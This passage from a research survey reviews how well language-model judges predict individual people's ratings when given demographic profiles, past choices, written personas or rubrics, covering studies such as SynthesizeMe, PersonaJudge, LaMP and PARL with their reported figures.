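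Without a profile, the gaps between the model and the men are 0, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.01, which add up to 0.97, so s = 1 − 0.97/4 ≈ 0.76. With the profile, the gaps are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, which add up to 0.35, so s ≈ 0.91. The profile improved the score by about 0.15.

For the women, the same calculation gives a rise from about 0.64 to 0.67. But when told it was a woman, the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all," while half the women had chosen something else. A positive Δs shows that the judge moved closer to the group, but the judge can still misjudge how the group's answers are divided.

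### Whose ratings a judge matches without a profile

When given no profile, the judges rated most like White annotators and annotators with a college degree. The average gap in s between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.089 means about 36% of the probability is one step further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators'. Gaps between men and women were below 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, and most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

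Some of the racial gap arises because many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator, and a judge that spreads its probability over several options can't score well against a single rating. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, the gaps for base models shrank a lot and a few reversed. The gaps for instruction-tuned models also shrank, but all of these models remained closer to White annotators than to the other groups, so the direction of the gap is better established than its size.

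The pattern also varies by task. On offensiveness, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to annotators with a high-school education or less. College-educated annotators had the closest match overall because they were well ahead on politeness, where all 12 models matched them best.

### What the profile changes

Adding a profile helped 10 of the 11 base models, with an average gain of 0.014. Base models' probability distributions are almost flat, so the gain could have come from reshaping them. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also counted how often the model's most likely option was the group's most common rating. The gain on this measure was larger, 0.032. Base models were still worse judges than instruction-tuned models, which they trailed by 0.077 without a profile.

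Demographic profiles helped five of the instruction-tuned models, hurt five and left two unchanged, and their average effect was close to zero. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but model size was unrelated to how much a profile helped.

The near-zero average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Profiles brought instruction-tuned judges closer to White annotators, men, and people with a high-school or college education, but took them further from Asian and Black annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss was for Black annotators. When a judge had instructions to rate as a Black annotator, s was 0.033 lower than when the same judge had no instructions about race. Occhipinti and colleagues say profiles help majority groups and harm minority groups. That fits the results for race but not for education, where high-school graduates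 gained and people with graduate degrees lost.

Profiles hurt most on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.035 for both Asian annotators and women. Combining two attributes in a profile did not help, and the score for Black women fell by 0.087, the largest loss in the study. On intimacy, the only reliable loss was 0.018, for Black annotators, and on politeness no minority profile caused a reliable loss. Averaged across the three tasks, base models improved for every group.

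The losses also appeared with a second version of the prompt, in which the model stated its own identity in a mock interview. With this version, the effect on instruction-tuned models was negative for all sixteen groups examined.

### Where the shift goes wrong

A good judge would shift its rating for a group by as much as that group's ratings differ from everyone else's. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this by converting the five options to numbers from 0 to 1 and comparing the judge's shift with the group's actual difference. These are the figures for offensiveness.

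| Group | Shift in instruction-tuned models | How far the group's ratings differ from the average | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.080 | +0.052 | +0.005 |
| Women | +0.039 | +0.003 | −0.026 |
| Asian | +0.010 | −0.003 | −0.031 |
| Men | −0.004 | +0.006 | −0.044 |
| White | −0.026 | −0.018 | −0.070 |

Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average. Instruction-tuned judges given a Black profile also raised their ratings, but by 0.080, about 50% more than the real difference. Women's ratings hardly differed from the average, yet the judges rated comments 0.039 higher when given a female profile. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile triggers a stereotype about who takes offense. The results for women are the clearest evidence for this because there was almost no real difference to exaggerate.

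Overshooting can't explain the whole loss for Black annotators, however. If a judge's ratings without a profile match the average of all annotators, they are 0.052 too low for Black annotators, and a shift of 0.080 improves them to 0.028 too high. The exaggerated shift can do harm when the judge already rates comments as more offensive than the average annotator does. For example, if the judge starts 0.05 above the average, its ratings for Black annotators are almost exactly right without the profile and 0.078 too high with it.

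The other evidence in the study fits this account. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a judge's ratings, the less similar they became to people's ratings (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, larger increases went with greater similarity (+0.75), because the judges' ratings started far too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people, and almost any increase brought them closer. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the judges' politeness ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. Asian annotators, for example, rated emails as less polite than average, but their profile raised the judges' ratings.

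This also makes the base models' gains less impressive. Without a profile, they rated offensiveness too high, and most profiles lowered their ratings. The ratings fell by 0.070 for White annotators, who differed from the average by only 0.018, and barely changed for Black annotators, who differed most. A model can make a general correction like this without knowing anything about the groups. Hu and Collier's models may have benefited in the same way, since their average error fell but they did not get better at explaining differences between people.

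### How far these results reach

All three tasks are in English and come from one collection, whose annotators are all from the United States, as Orlikowski and colleagues note. The profiles contained at most two attributes, because narrower groups would have left too few annotators to compare with. Even so, some groups had only one annotator for a text, and Occhipinti and colleagues had to drop non-binary and Hispanic or Latino annotators. They resampled the annotators to check whether this noise had produced the main result, and the loss for Black annotators stayed between 0.020 and 0.048.

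Matching a group is also easier than predicting a person. If half the men in a group choose one option and half choose another, a judge can reproduce that split perfectly and still be right about only half of them. In the earlier results of Dong and colleagues, which concern predicting individuals, extra demographic facts did little to improve the judge's predictions of real preferences.

### Where demographic profiles have helped

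Some recent studies report clear gains from demographic profiles. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on five rating tasks, using every combination of the available attributes. They scored the models with weighted kappa, where 1 is a perfect match. On toxicity, a well-chosen profile improved four of the five models. Mistral's score rose from 0.276 to 0.323 with a profile containing only political affiliation and sexual orientation or gender identity. On an emotion identification task, age alone raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points.

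The best profiles usually had one to three attributes, and the full set was never best, so adding attributes can make a profile worse. The study's gains are probably somewhat inflated, because eight attributes allow 255 combinations, and the best of them will look good partly by luck.

In the same study, four of the five models did best on politeness without any profile, and telling Llama the annotator's race cut its score from 0.349 to 0.252. On offensiveness, though, telling Qwen the annotator's race raised its score from 0.205 to 0.256. So a developer can't assume that an attribute that helps one model will help another. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found that how strongly an attribute influenced people's ratings did not predict how useful it was in a prompt. That seems to contradict Hu and Collier, whose models did better on questions that the profile predicted well. A likely reason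 is that the profile explained some of Hu and Collier's survey questions very well, while attributes have only weak effects on ratings of texts.

Reward models gained even less. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) gave them demographic prompts on OpinionQA's survey questions. It found almost no statistically significant effects, and most of the models did better without the prompts.

The strongest evidence for using demographic profiles comes from asking models to estimate a group's views instead of answering as one of its members. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the answers with the views of at least 50 people from each group. A single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average answer of three to five women asked directly. It was also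 more accurate than one person's guess about the group, whether or not that person belonged to it.

The reason is mostly statistical. Suppose that 40% of women find a comment toxic. Each woman answers yes or no, so the average of four answers typically misses the true figure by about 24 percentage points. A model that is off by that much estimates the figure as well as four women do, which helps a researcher who wants a rough group average and can afford only a few annotators. This advantage disappears with more annotators, because their average becomes more accurate while the model's bias stays the same.

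Amin and colleagues also found limits to this advantage. On a second dataset of conversations, the error of GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, grew steadily as the group became more specific, for example from college graduates to Black women with a college degree. The error was also generally higher for less common groups. In a test of whether estimates capture differences between groups, and not just which comments are toxic, people were significantly better than most of the models at separating men's views from those of non-binary people. Instruction-tuning and similar training made models' answers much steadier but usually increased their bias, which is consistent with Occhipinti and colleagues' results for instruction-tuned judges. Testers who have some real ratings can correct such a bias statistically, but they can't detect it from the profile alone.

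## Judging from a person's past choices

Unlike a demographic profile, which describes a group, a preference history records one person's choices. If someone has picked the shorter of two answers nine times out of ten, a judge can make a fair guess at their next choice without knowing their age or religion. Researchers usually copy past choices into the judge's prompt, search the history for choices relevant to the new question, or have a language model condense the history into a written persona. Other methods turn a person's writing into a grading rubric or train a model to represent each user as a list of numbers.

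Records of a person's past choices rarely include the reasons. Suppose a user asks how to appeal a parking fine and prefers a short answer that quotes the law to a long, friendly one. The user may like brevity or legal detail, or may have spotted a mistake in the long answer. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, who developed the SynthesizeMe method in 2025, call this uncertainty the problem of preference attribution. One choice isn't enough to identify the reason, and most users in research datasets have made only a few.

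### Showing the judge raw examples

The simplest method is to put past cases and the person's verdicts in the prompt, add the new case, and have the model predict the person's verdict on it. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, used this method in the overall winning entry to a competition on predicting how individual annotators label texts. Their prompt began with the annotator's demographics, followed by as many of the annotator's past labels, chosen at random, as would fit in 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). They also trained their model, a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, on more than 40 other datasets and then on the competition's own data.

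The table shows what happened on the two larger datasets when they removed parts of the system. Lower numbers are better.

| Version | Irony: share of labels wrong | Sarcasm: distance from the real rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full system (about 16 past labels for irony, 29 for sarcasm) | 28.9% | 0.156 |
| Without demographics | 29.5% | 0.156 |
| With only one past label | 30.5% | 0.185 |
| Without the extra training | 33.6% | 0.192 |
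| Always the most frequent label | 31.6% | 0.239 |

Past labels were more useful than demographics, but they didn't help much by themselves. On irony, the model without extra training was given the same past labels and still made more mistakes than a rule that always picks the most frequent label. These labels are for single texts. Choosing between two chatbot answers may be harder, because the judge has to infer what the person liked about one and disliked about the other.

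*Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), which predicts customers' choices from their earlier ones, found that performance generally improved when the prompt included more of a customer's history. But it warns that a longer prompt may impair a model's reasoning.

### Retrieving the relevant choices

If a person's history is too long for the prompt, or most of it concerns other subjects, a program can select the relevant cases. Typically it scores how similar in meaning each past case is to the new question and puts the top few in the prompt. For a question about vegetarian recipes, it selects the person's earlier choices about food and leaves out the ones about politics.

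*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a user-blind judge on PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the user-blind version agreed with users on 56.3% of PRISM pairs and 64.4% of Arena pairs. With one retrieved example, agreement fell to 54.4% and 59.7%. With five, it was 56.5% and 62.4%. Results were similar with Llama 3.3 70B, and retrieval never beat the user-blind judge by more than about half a point. The Arena figures have a margin of error of four or five points, so the losses there are uncertain, but there is no sign of a gain.

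A likely reason, given in *Less Is Personal* (2026), is that a record can be relevant without being personal. If a user once rejected an answer about vegetarian protein because it was plainly wrong, almost anyone would have done the same, so the choice is on topic but doesn't help the judge distinguish this user from others. The paper tests for this by replacing one of the user's records with an equally relevant record from somebody else. If the result is just as good, the original record added nothing personal. The paper applies this test to systems that write personalized answers, but it would work for judges too.

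Researchers can also select examples by the label the person gave. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing examples for the same competition. According to the organizers' overview, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the team compared semantic and label-based criteria, with ten examples per annotator. The team came second overall and got 30.0% of the irony labels wrong, while the winners, who chose examples at random, got 28.9% wrong. The winners also trained their model more heavily and gave it more examples, so these results don't show whether careful selection is worth the effort.

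### Condensing the history into a persona

*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) contains a simple version of the third method. One prompt gives a model the user's previous preference summary and a list of new cases, each with the question, the chosen item and the rejected item. The model updates the summary, removing anything the new choices contradict. A second prompt gives this summary to a judge along with two new answers. The summary is much shorter than the history, and the user can read it. But if the model guesses the wrong reason for a choice, that guess appears in the summary as a fact about the user.

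SynthesizeMe tries to prevent this by testing its guesses before using them. It works in three steps.

1. **Reasoning about past choices.** The model reads one of the user's old questions and both answers, explains which answer the user might prefer, and makes a prediction. The program discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict other choices by the same user, which it held back for validation.
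2. **Writing a persona.** The model turns the surviving explanations and choices into a description of the user. Ryan and colleagues tuned the instruction for this step with software that rewrites prompts automatically. They tuned it only on PRISM users, and it also worked on Arena users.
3. **Selecting examples.** The program repeats the first step with the persona in the prompt and keeps the past choices that lead to the best predictions on the held-back ones. The judge finally receives the persona and these examples.

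SynthesizeMe usually has only 5 to 15 choices per user and validates on an even smaller held-back set, so the best of ten attempts may have scored highest by luck. A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was right.

### How well SynthesizeMe predicts choices

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on PersonalRewardBench, which they built by filtering Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept users who had made at least five comparisons, and questions that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalization. They then kept only the answer pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. This left 131 Arena users with 1,338 pairs and 723 PRISM users with 16,705 pairs. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is an unrelated benchmark that uses answer pairs written to follow or violate a user's rubric.

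The last filter removes pairs in which one answer is obviously better, so the scores are far below the 72.8% that Dong and colleagues reported on PRISM. By design, it also selects pairs that are hard for judges with no information about the user. The table shows agreement for two sizes of Meta's Llama model, and guessing would score 50%.

| What the judge received | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
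|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographic profile | no data | no data | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Running list of facts about the user | 58.1% | 57.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| SynthesizeMe persona only | 59.2% | 53.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| SynthesizeMe examples only | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |

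The 8B figures with a persona come from prompts using the instruction that Ryan and colleagues tuned on the 70B model. The margin of error is about four points on Arena and just over one point on PRISM.

With the 70B model, the full method beat the user-blind judge by 5.3 points on Arena and 2.6 on PRISM, and it beat the demographic profile by 3.1. But the examples alone did at least as well, and the persona alone did slightly worse than no information. Well-chosen examples seem to be enough for the larger model. The persona was more useful to the 8B model, perhaps because the smaller model is worse at finding the pattern in the examples. With the even smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the demographic profile did best on PRISM, with 55.0% against 52.1% for the full method.

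Ryan and colleagues also trained a 70B reward model on the two datasets without any personal information. It scored 71.5% on Arena and 63.5% on PRISM, far above every personalized judge in the table. Learning what users of these platforms generally like helped prediction more than anything the judges learned about one user. Adding SynthesizeMe's personas to the trained model changed its score by less than the margin of error.

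Newer models gained less from the method. It improved 12 of 14 results across seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, but the gains on PRISM were between 0.5 and 2.8 points. On Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 68.1% to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google trained the Gemini models on the published Arena data, which would make them unusually good even without the method.

When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues reran SynthesizeMe with two other judges, it raised their scores by 0.9 to 1.8 points on PRISM and made almost no difference on Arena. Plain summaries, written by a model asked to describe the user, did about as well on PRISM. SynthesizeMe's elaborate validation may therefore add little.

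One reason could be that the personas are too generic to distinguish one user from another. PRISM participants had stated what they most wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched its own user's statement. The 70B model's personas matched 56.1% of the time, but they also matched a randomly chosen user's statement 46 to 47% of the time.

Longer histories seem to help. On Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional choice, up to 15, and five choices were enough to beat the user-blind judge. However, the accuracy at each history length includes only users with at least that many choices, so part of the rise may come from differences between users who stay on the site and those who leave. Having similar questions in the history also helps. When the new question was unlike those in the user's history, SynthesizeMe and another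 persona-writing method scored 14 to 18 points lower in tests by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues. Their own method, which learns its representation of users from many people's choices, lost only about four points.

### Value profiles

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much a written persona loses compared with the choices it summarizes. They had one model read some of a person's ratings and write a value profile, which describes the values that might explain those ratings. They then trained a second model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict the person's other ratings from the profile. They also trained separate versions that received the raw ratings, a demographic profile or nothing about the person. They trained each version on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

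Their measure rests on how much probability the second model gives to the rating that the person actually chose. The loss is −log p, where p is that probability, averaged over all the test cases. Information about a person is useful to the extent that it lowers the loss, so

information in the profile = loss with nothing − loss with the profile,

and the share of information that the profile keeps is

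(loss with nothing − loss with the profile) / (loss with nothing − loss with the raw ratings).

For example, if the loss is 0.90 with no information about the person, 0.80 with the raw ratings and 0.82 with the profile, the profile keeps 0.08 of the 0.10 reduction, or 80%. On each of the four large datasets, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70%. One of those datasets, ValuePrism, has no real raters, because Sorensen and colleagues treated each moral value as if it were a person. The other three cover survey opinions, hate speech and toxic conversations. The results on two smaller datasets, including PRISM, were too noisy to rely on.

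A person's raw ratings were the best predictor, followed by value profiles and then demographics. On OpinionQA, however, demographics were more informative than value profiles because of political affiliation. Combining profiles with demographics usually worked better than using either alone.

A few profiles can predict many people's ratings. Sorensen and colleagues selected a small number of profiles from a set of 100 and assigned each rater to the one that best predicted their ratings. Two profiles kept 60% of the information in the raw ratings on the toxicity dataset and 51% on OpinionQA. With eight, the predictions were about as good as with a separate profile for each person. On OpinionQA, one group was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, although the method had no access to anyone's politics. For hate speech, small sets of profiles kept much less of the information,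 so people may disagree about it in more varied ways.

A person can also read and correct their profile. In a test of whether the predictions follow from the profiles, Gemini had to match two profiles to two sets of predicted ratings. It succeeded 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, and did worst on PRISM. But Sorensen and colleagues warn that different values can explain the same ratings, so the model may infer the wrong ones, and that people may not want a system to infer their values at all.

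### PersonaJudge

He and colleagues asked whether a judge does better when it also knows why people made their choices. Despite the similar name, their method, PersonaJudge, has little in common with the technique in *Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which steers a model's wording as it generates text.

Thirty-two professional annotators made 4,200 judgments of answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. In one task they judged which answer was more helpful, and in the other which was more harmless. Each task had 700 conversations and 21 annotators, ten of whom did both tasks. Three annotators judged each conversation, and each annotator judged 100 conversations per task. They could prefer answer A, prefer answer B or choose neutral.

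The software recorded each annotator's clicks, scrolling and pauses. Afterwards the annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained their decisions aloud. A judgment took just under a minute, and explaining it took about five minutes more.

For each annotator, 40 judgments served as a pool of examples and the other 60 as test cases. PersonaJudge predicts a verdict in two rounds. In the first, the judge is given examples labeled "preference" or "no preference" and predicts whether the annotator has a preference in the new case. If it predicts none, the verdict is neutral. Otherwise, in the second round, the judge is given examples in which the annotator preferred one answer, and predicts which answer the annotator prefers now.

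He and colleagues compared 64 configurations, varying what the examples contained, how many there were (one, two, four or eight) and which model judged (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 or Amazon Nova Premier). These models are now old. Random guessing would score 0.333.

| What the judge received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (user-blind) | 0.452 | 0.496 |
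| Verdicts | 0.489 | 0.501 |
| Verdicts and interface logs | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Verdicts, interface logs and explanations | 0.469 | 0.510 |
| Verdicts and explanations | 0.505 | 0.537 |
| Average of all 64 configurations | 0.480 | 0.510 |
| Recommended configuration | 0.581 | 0.558 |

Spoken explanations gave the best results, although on harmlessness their gain over verdicts alone wasn't statistically significant. An explanation addresses the attribution problem because the annotator says what mattered. Interface logs lowered the score on both tasks whenever He and colleagues added them. A long pause might mean careful thought or an interruption, and the judge can't distinguish the two. Summaries such as total reading time might work better than the raw list of events, but He and colleagues didn't test them.

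Accuracy stopped improving after about four examples. The recommended configuration uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight verdicts and their explanations, which take an annotator roughly 40 minutes to record. It beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues compared all 64 configurations and reported the result on the same 60 cases per annotator. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three configurations on harmlessness and none on helpfulness were significantly better than the user-blind judge.

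### Predicting indifference

Annotators chose "neutral" in 43.9% of the harmlessness cases and 31.1% of the helpfulness cases. Every user-blind judge did so in at most 4% of cases. A judge that never predicts "neutral" can't score above about 0.56 on harmlessness or 0.69 on helpfulness.

PersonaJudge predicted neutral in 10 to 20% of cases, depending on the model and the task. It recognized 36% of the annotators' neutral verdicts on harmlessness and 24% on helpfulness, which seems to account for its whole average gain. When annotators did prefer one answer, PersonaJudge picked the right one about 58% of the time on harmlessness and 63% on helpfulness. Judging from its overall scores, the user-blind judge was right in nearly 80% of those cases on harmlessness and about 70% on helpfulness. On average, then, the examples made the judge better at recognizing when people are indifferent but worse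 at predicting which answer they prefer.

### Did the judge learn about the person?

Examples from anyone might teach a judge how often people choose neutral. To check whether the judge learned more than this, He and colleagues scored its predictions for one annotator against the verdicts of another who had judged the same conversation. Accuracy fell from 0.477 to 0.450 on harmlessness and from 0.515 to 0.471 on helpfulness. Both differences were statistically significant, so the judge did learn something specific to the annotator.

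They treat a growing advantage as the sign of real personalization, because more examples should reveal more about the person. On harmlessness, the advantage grew from zero with one example to about four points with four examples. On helpfulness, it was already four points with one example and stayed there. One verdict can reveal little about a person, so some of the helpfulness advantage may have another source.

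He and colleagues next tested PersonaJudge on cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged the conversation. These made up 20.2% of the harmlessness cases and 23.3% of the helpfulness cases. A judge that always predicts the majority's verdict would get all of them wrong, while PersonaJudge got 36.7% and 36.0% right. He and colleagues present this as accuracy that no knowledge of the group could produce, but guessing at random among three options would get 33% right, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

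They also report that when PersonaJudge departed from the majority in these cases, it chose the annotator's verdict 62 to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is better evidence, though a judge could get this result partly by learning which label the annotator uses most. On harmlessness, PersonaJudge also departed from the majority in about 48% of cases where the annotator had agreed with the majority, so most of its departures were mistakes.

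### The per-person majority baseline

The strictest baseline always predicts each annotator's most frequent label. If someone chose neutral in 80 of 100 cases, it predicts neutral for all their future cases and is correct about 80% of the time, without reading any answers. A judge that doesn't beat this baseline may have learned only how the person tends to use the scale. That knowledge is useless for choosing between two answers, because a judge relying on it alone gives the same verdict on every pair.

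PersonaJudge didn't clearly beat the rule. Averaged over all configurations, it scored 1.9 points below the rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The recommended configuration scored 8 to 9 points above the rule on both tasks, but He and colleagues don't report a significance test for that gap. In their conference poster, they conclude that the method complements judges that predict the consensus and doesn't replace them.

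The prompt's design may be partly responsible. In the first round, He and colleagues balanced the examples so that about half showed a preference and half didn't. This hides how often each person chooses neutral, which is the information the simple rule uses. Adding that frequency to the prompt would be easy to try.

On harmlessness, the four user-blind judges agreed with one annotator only 5 to 18% of the time, presumably because that person nearly always chose neutral. PersonaJudge raised agreement to 53% on average, one of the largest gains in the study, but always predicting neutral would probably have done much better.

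### Who is hard to predict

PersonaJudge predicted some annotators much better than others. Averaged over all configurations, its accuracy ranged from 0.375 for the least predictable annotator to 0.565 for the most predictable on harmlessness, and from 0.386 to 0.655 on helpfulness. Accuracy was lower for annotators who chose neutral more often, with a correlation of only −0.27 on harmlessness but −0.89 on helpfulness. It was also lower for annotators who disagreed with the others more often, with correlations of −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness.

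The two findings probably have different causes. People who disagree with the group are hard to predict because the judge falls back on its general sense of which answer is better, and they don't share that sense. People who often choose neutral are hard for this judge because it rarely predicts neutral. Someone who is indifferent nine times out of ten would be very easy to predict for a judge that guessed neutral more often.

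Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, how easy a person was to predict on one task correlated only weakly with how easy they were to predict on the other (0.18). How often they chose neutral correlated much more strongly across the two tasks (0.73). If that holds for more than ten people, a tester could measure how often someone chooses neutral on one task and use it to correct a judge's predictions for that person on another.

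## Benchmarks built from people's own writing, from LaMP onward

Recording people's choices and reasons, as PersonaJudge does, is slow. Writing is easier to collect because people have already produced huge numbers of reviews, headlines, emails and forum posts. A researcher can hide one piece of a person's writing, give a model the rest, and check how closely the model's text resembles the hidden piece.

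### LaMP

*LaMP* (Language Model Personalization; Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) contains seven tasks of this kind. Each test case has an input x, a target output y, and a user profile. The profile is a preference history that lists the person's earlier inputs, each paired with an output they produced or approved.

| Task | What the model predicts | Source | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Citations | Which of two papers the person cites in a new paper | Citation Network Dataset | Accuracy |
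| 2. Film tags | Which of 15 tags the person gives a film | MovieLens | Accuracy, F1 |
| 3. Product ratings | How many stars go with a review the person wrote | Amazon | Average error |
| 4. Headlines | The headline the journalist gave an article | Huffington Post | ROUGE |
| 5. Paper titles | The title the researcher gave an abstract | Citation Network Dataset | ROUGE |
| 6. Email subjects | The subject line the sender wrote | Avocado, a private email collection | ROUGE |
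| 7. Tweets | The person's own wording of a tweet | Sentiment140 | ROUGE |

Salemi and colleagues split the data in two ways. One split tests the model on people it never saw in training. The other tests it on each person's most recent items and uses the older ones as the profile.

ROUGE measures how many words two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L counts the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Suppose a journalist wrote "Senate delays vote on farm bill" and a model suggests "Farm bill vote delayed again in Senate." Four words match, out of six in the real headline and seven in the model's, which gives a ROUGE-1 score of 8/13, or 0.62. A second model suggests "Senate delays vote on prison bill," which is about the wrong bill but scores 0.83 because five of its six words match.

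Adding a profile improved results on every task. Salemi and colleagues trained a small model, FlanT5-base, and used a search program to pick items from the person's profile for each input. For people new to the model, accuracy on citations rose from 51.8% without a profile to 75.4% with 16 profile items. On headlines, ROUGE-1 rose only from 0.153 to 0.186.

Some of these gains did not come from personalization. On email subjects, ROUGE-1 rose from 0.379 to 0.587 with items from the sender's own profile, but a random item from anyone's profile raised it to 0.473. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from seeing any example of a subject line, not specifically the sender's.

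### Why a close match is not the person's verdict

Nobody in LaMP read the models' headlines or email subjects and said whether they liked them. The score assumes that people like a text more the closer it is to what they wrote themselves. That assumption can be wrong in both directions. The journalist might prefer the model's headline to their own, and would certainly reject the one about the prison bill.

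The assumption that people's own writing shows which answers they would prefer is weakest for chatbots. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata) points out that people read an assistant's answers and don't write them, so there is no text of theirs to compare an answer with. Someone's writing style is also a poor guide to what they like to read. A person who sends short messages without punctuation may want full paragraphs back.

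The first three LaMP tasks avoid this problem, since the person chose each citation, tag and star rating. The citation task even resembles a personalized judge's task, because the model has to pick which of two options the person chose. But the options are research papers, and the choice of which to cite depends more on subject than on quality. In the rating task the model reads the person's own review, so it mostly has to recognize how pleased the reviewer sounds.

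Researchers still use word overlap to score generated text. In its tests on LaMP, *Less Is Personal* used ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L to score headlines, paper titles and tweets generated by Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model.

### Model judges that compare texts

Language models can recognize when two differently worded texts make the same point, so researchers began using them in place of ROUGE. An early attempt, *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023), introduced AuPEL, a judge that separately assesses a text's quality, relevance to the task and degree of personalization. The paper reports that AuPEL was more accurate and more consistent than trained human raters. But those raters weren't the people whose writing the models were imitating, so the comparison doesn't show how closely AuPEL's judgments match those people's own.

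Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025) hold in *ExPerT* that only the person who wrote the prompt can reliably assess the answer. Since researchers can't keep asking the same people, ExPerT uses what the person wrote as a reference. A language model breaks the reference and the generated text into small separate points, or aspects, and notes the evidence for each. It then matches the aspects of the two texts and checks how well they agree in content and style.

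*MIRROR* (2026) uses a similar judge and spells out the arithmetic for content. Recall is the share of the reference's points that the new text makes, and precision is the share of the new text's points that the reference supports. The content score is their harmonic mean:

content score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the person made five points and the model made four, and three of the points match, recall is 0.60, precision is 0.75, and the score, their harmonic mean, is 0.67. The score is low if either number is low, so a model can't score well by making every point it can think of.

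Salemi and colleagues report that ExPerT matches human judgments modestly better than earlier automatic measures do. But those judgments came from outsiders, and by ExPerT's own premise, matching them can't show that the users would have agreed.

In a small study for *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), agreement among outside annotators was 0.779 on content, 0.641 on style and only 0.400 on how useful the text was. Checking a judge against such annotators is therefore most reliable for content and least reliable for usefulness, which is closest to what a user cares about.

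Evaluations still commonly give the judge the person's own text for comparison. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026), the judge's prompt contains what the author wrote for the task, and the judge scores features of the generated text, such as word choice and sentence length, from 1 to 5 by how well they match it.

### LaMP-QA: criteria from the asker's own account

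*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) scores an answer by how well it meets a list of the asker's needs, instead of using a reference text. Its questions were posted by people along with a longer account of their situation, which usually reveals what they hope an answer will cover. The benchmark covers three broad subjects: arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture.

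Each question in the test data has about five criteria. For "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?", they include communication with the supervisor, a comparison of the proposed methods, a middle ground, and the effect on productivity and data collection. Two answers with no wording in common can both meet these criteria, which avoids the problem of relying on a single reference answer.

*Personalized RewardBench*, which builds on LaMP-QA, reports that people gave the LaMP-QA criteria an alignment score of 4.9 out of 5. This supports the claim that the criteria reflect the asker's account. There is no similar evidence that the criteria predict the asker's opinion of an answer, because the askers never rated the answers. People also write the account before they see any answer, and a good answer may raise something they hadn't thought to mention.

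### Learning a rubric from a person's history

Most people don't explain what they want each time they ask for something. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, train a model to work out a person's criteria from their earlier writing. They call the method PARL, and they want a rubric, or list of criteria, to meet three principles:

- **Representativeness:** the rubric covers the main preferences that appear in the person's history.
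- **User-consistency:** each criterion holds across the person's history and doesn't come from a single task.
- **Discriminativeness:** the rubric can tell the person's own text from a good imitation by a model.

PARL first has a model read some of the person's past texts and propose criteria, each about one feature. A judge then tests every criterion on the same texts. With the strictest setting, PARL keeps only the criteria that all of those texts satisfy. A new text's score S is the average of its results on the remaining criteria.

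Those two steps aim at the first two principles. For the third, Qiu and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the rubric writer gets a numerical reward and learns to produce rubrics that earn more of it. They take one more text y that the person wrote, along with several models' imitations y′ of it, and compute

Γ = the product, over all imitations, of σ(κ × (S(y) − S(y′))).

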